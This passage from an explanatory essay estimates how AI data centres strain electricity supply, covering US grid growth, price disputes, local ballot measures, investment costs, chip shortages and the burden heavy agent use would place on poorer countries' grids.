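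American electricity demand is growing by close to 2% a year, or about 10 GW of average power. AI in the United States now draws perhaps 20 GW, so reaching 100 GW by 2030 would mean adding about 20 GW of capacity a year. Even if the sites averaged only 70% of full power, AI alone would need 14 GW more average power each year, which is more than the country's total growth today. Ostrovsky's forecast therefore depends on the United States adding electricity supply much faster than it does now, which it has not done since the 1980s.

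The effect of growing demand on electricity bills is disputed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower retail prices, since new customers help pay for existing power lines. Virginia and other states with many data centres often saw smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's faulty forecasts. Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, saw a much smaller increase.

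In November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten American states, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. There is some evidence for the complaint about air pollution. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's data centre after the company installed gas turbines.

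When a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it somewhere else, so these votes will probably delay construction more than they reduce it. Handmer's remote solar sites would avoid the neighbours but take up far more land.

### Why money and chips may run out first

Handmer and Patel estimate that electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of serving a model. Even at that share, doubling the price of power raises the total cost by only 10%, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone for power.

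Handmer says a company like Anthropic could absorb a hundredfold increase in the price of electricity. His example is a customer who pays $100 a month and uses 10 cents' worth of electricity. This holds for light users but not for heavy ones. Wickham estimates that his $5,871 worth of tokens took about $120 of electricity at 10 cents a kWh. At a hundred times that price, the electricity would cost $12,000, about twice as much as the tokens.

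Building data centres costs far more than powering them. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW. That is roughly $47 billion per gigawatt, though the commitments include long rental contracts as well as construction. The IEA forecasts that investors will put about $4 trillion into data centres by 2030, according to 金融界. Annual electricity use would rise by about 515 TWh, an average of 59 GW, which would require about 84 GW of capacity if the sites run at 70% of full power. The investment would then be about $48 billion per gigawatt, though some of the money will go to replacing old equipment.

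An H100 for everyone would need 12.3 TW, which would cost about $580 trillion at $47 billion per gigawatt. That is more than five years of world output, which is somewhat over $100 trillion a year. Most of the money would go to chips, which companies would have to replace every several years. Agents for everyone at Hausfather's level of use would cost about $48 trillion, or five months of world output. Twenty prompts a day for everyone would cost about $100 billion.

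Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of world output. That pays for about 21 GW of capacity, while the world's average electricity supply grows by 126 GW each year. Building enough data centres to use all the new supply would cost about $5.9 trillion a year, more than 5% of world output. Investors would run out of money well before AI could use all the growth in electricity supply.

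Data centres are likely to get 9% of the growth in electricity supply, or 11 GW of the 126 GW. But 21 GW of new data-centre capacity running at 70% of full power needs nearly 15 GW. A lack of power can therefore delay construction in the next few years, as the queues show, even though the world as a whole has plenty. AI companies can get more power by paying more, but building power lines still takes years.

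Chips are also scarce. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought more computing. Those two companies had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can grow for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer do this, keeping up their fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its spending each year. It thinks this is possible only if AI starts to make the whole economy grow much faster.

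OpenAI's growth suggests that electricity supply has not yet stopped well-funded companies from expanding. Its data centres had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it expects more than 10 GW in 2027.

### Countries with little electricity

The same AI use would take a larger share of the electricity supply in some countries than in others, which world totals don't show. The table compares three levels of use with each country's electricity supply per person, which includes what factories and offices use. The last row is for a country with 200 kWh per person a year, roughly Nigeria's level.

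| Electricity supply per person | 20 prompts a day (0.25 W) | Always-on coding agent (43 W) | Hausfather's agents (125 W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1,500 W | 0.02% | 3% | 8% |
| European Union, 710 W | 0.04% | 6% | 18% |
| World average, 445 W | 0.06% | 10% | 28% |
| India, 160 W | 0.2% | 27% | 78% |
| 200 kWh a year, 23 W | 1% | 190% | 550% |

Chatbot use would fit within the electricity supply everywhere, even in the last row of the table. But an Indian who used agents as heavily as Hausfather would need nearly four-fifths of the country's present supply per person. Down To Earth reports that the IEA expects India's demand to grow by 6.4% a year to 2030, one of the fastest rates in the world. If all of that growth went to agents, everyone in India could reach Hausfather's level of use in about nine years. On the same assumption, the United States would take about four years with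 growth of 2% a year.

People can use AI that runs on another country's electricity, as when someone in Lagos uses a data centre in Virginia over the internet. A weak grid therefore doesn't stop people from using AI, but it makes it hard for their country to host data centres, and its users have to pay prices that richer customers have bid up.

Poorer countries also compete with data centres for gas, turbines and transformers, and they lose out when prices rise. The IEA reports that Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imports, had to restrict electricity use when the 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Average wholesale electricity prices in the United States hardly changed.

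In emerging economies outside China, much of the growth in electricity supply has more urgent uses than AI agents. About 85% of households there live with extreme heat, but fewer than 20% have air conditioning, according to IEA figures in 金融界. An air conditioner that draws 1 kW for eight hours uses 8 kWh, nearly as much as Hausfather's agents use in three days.
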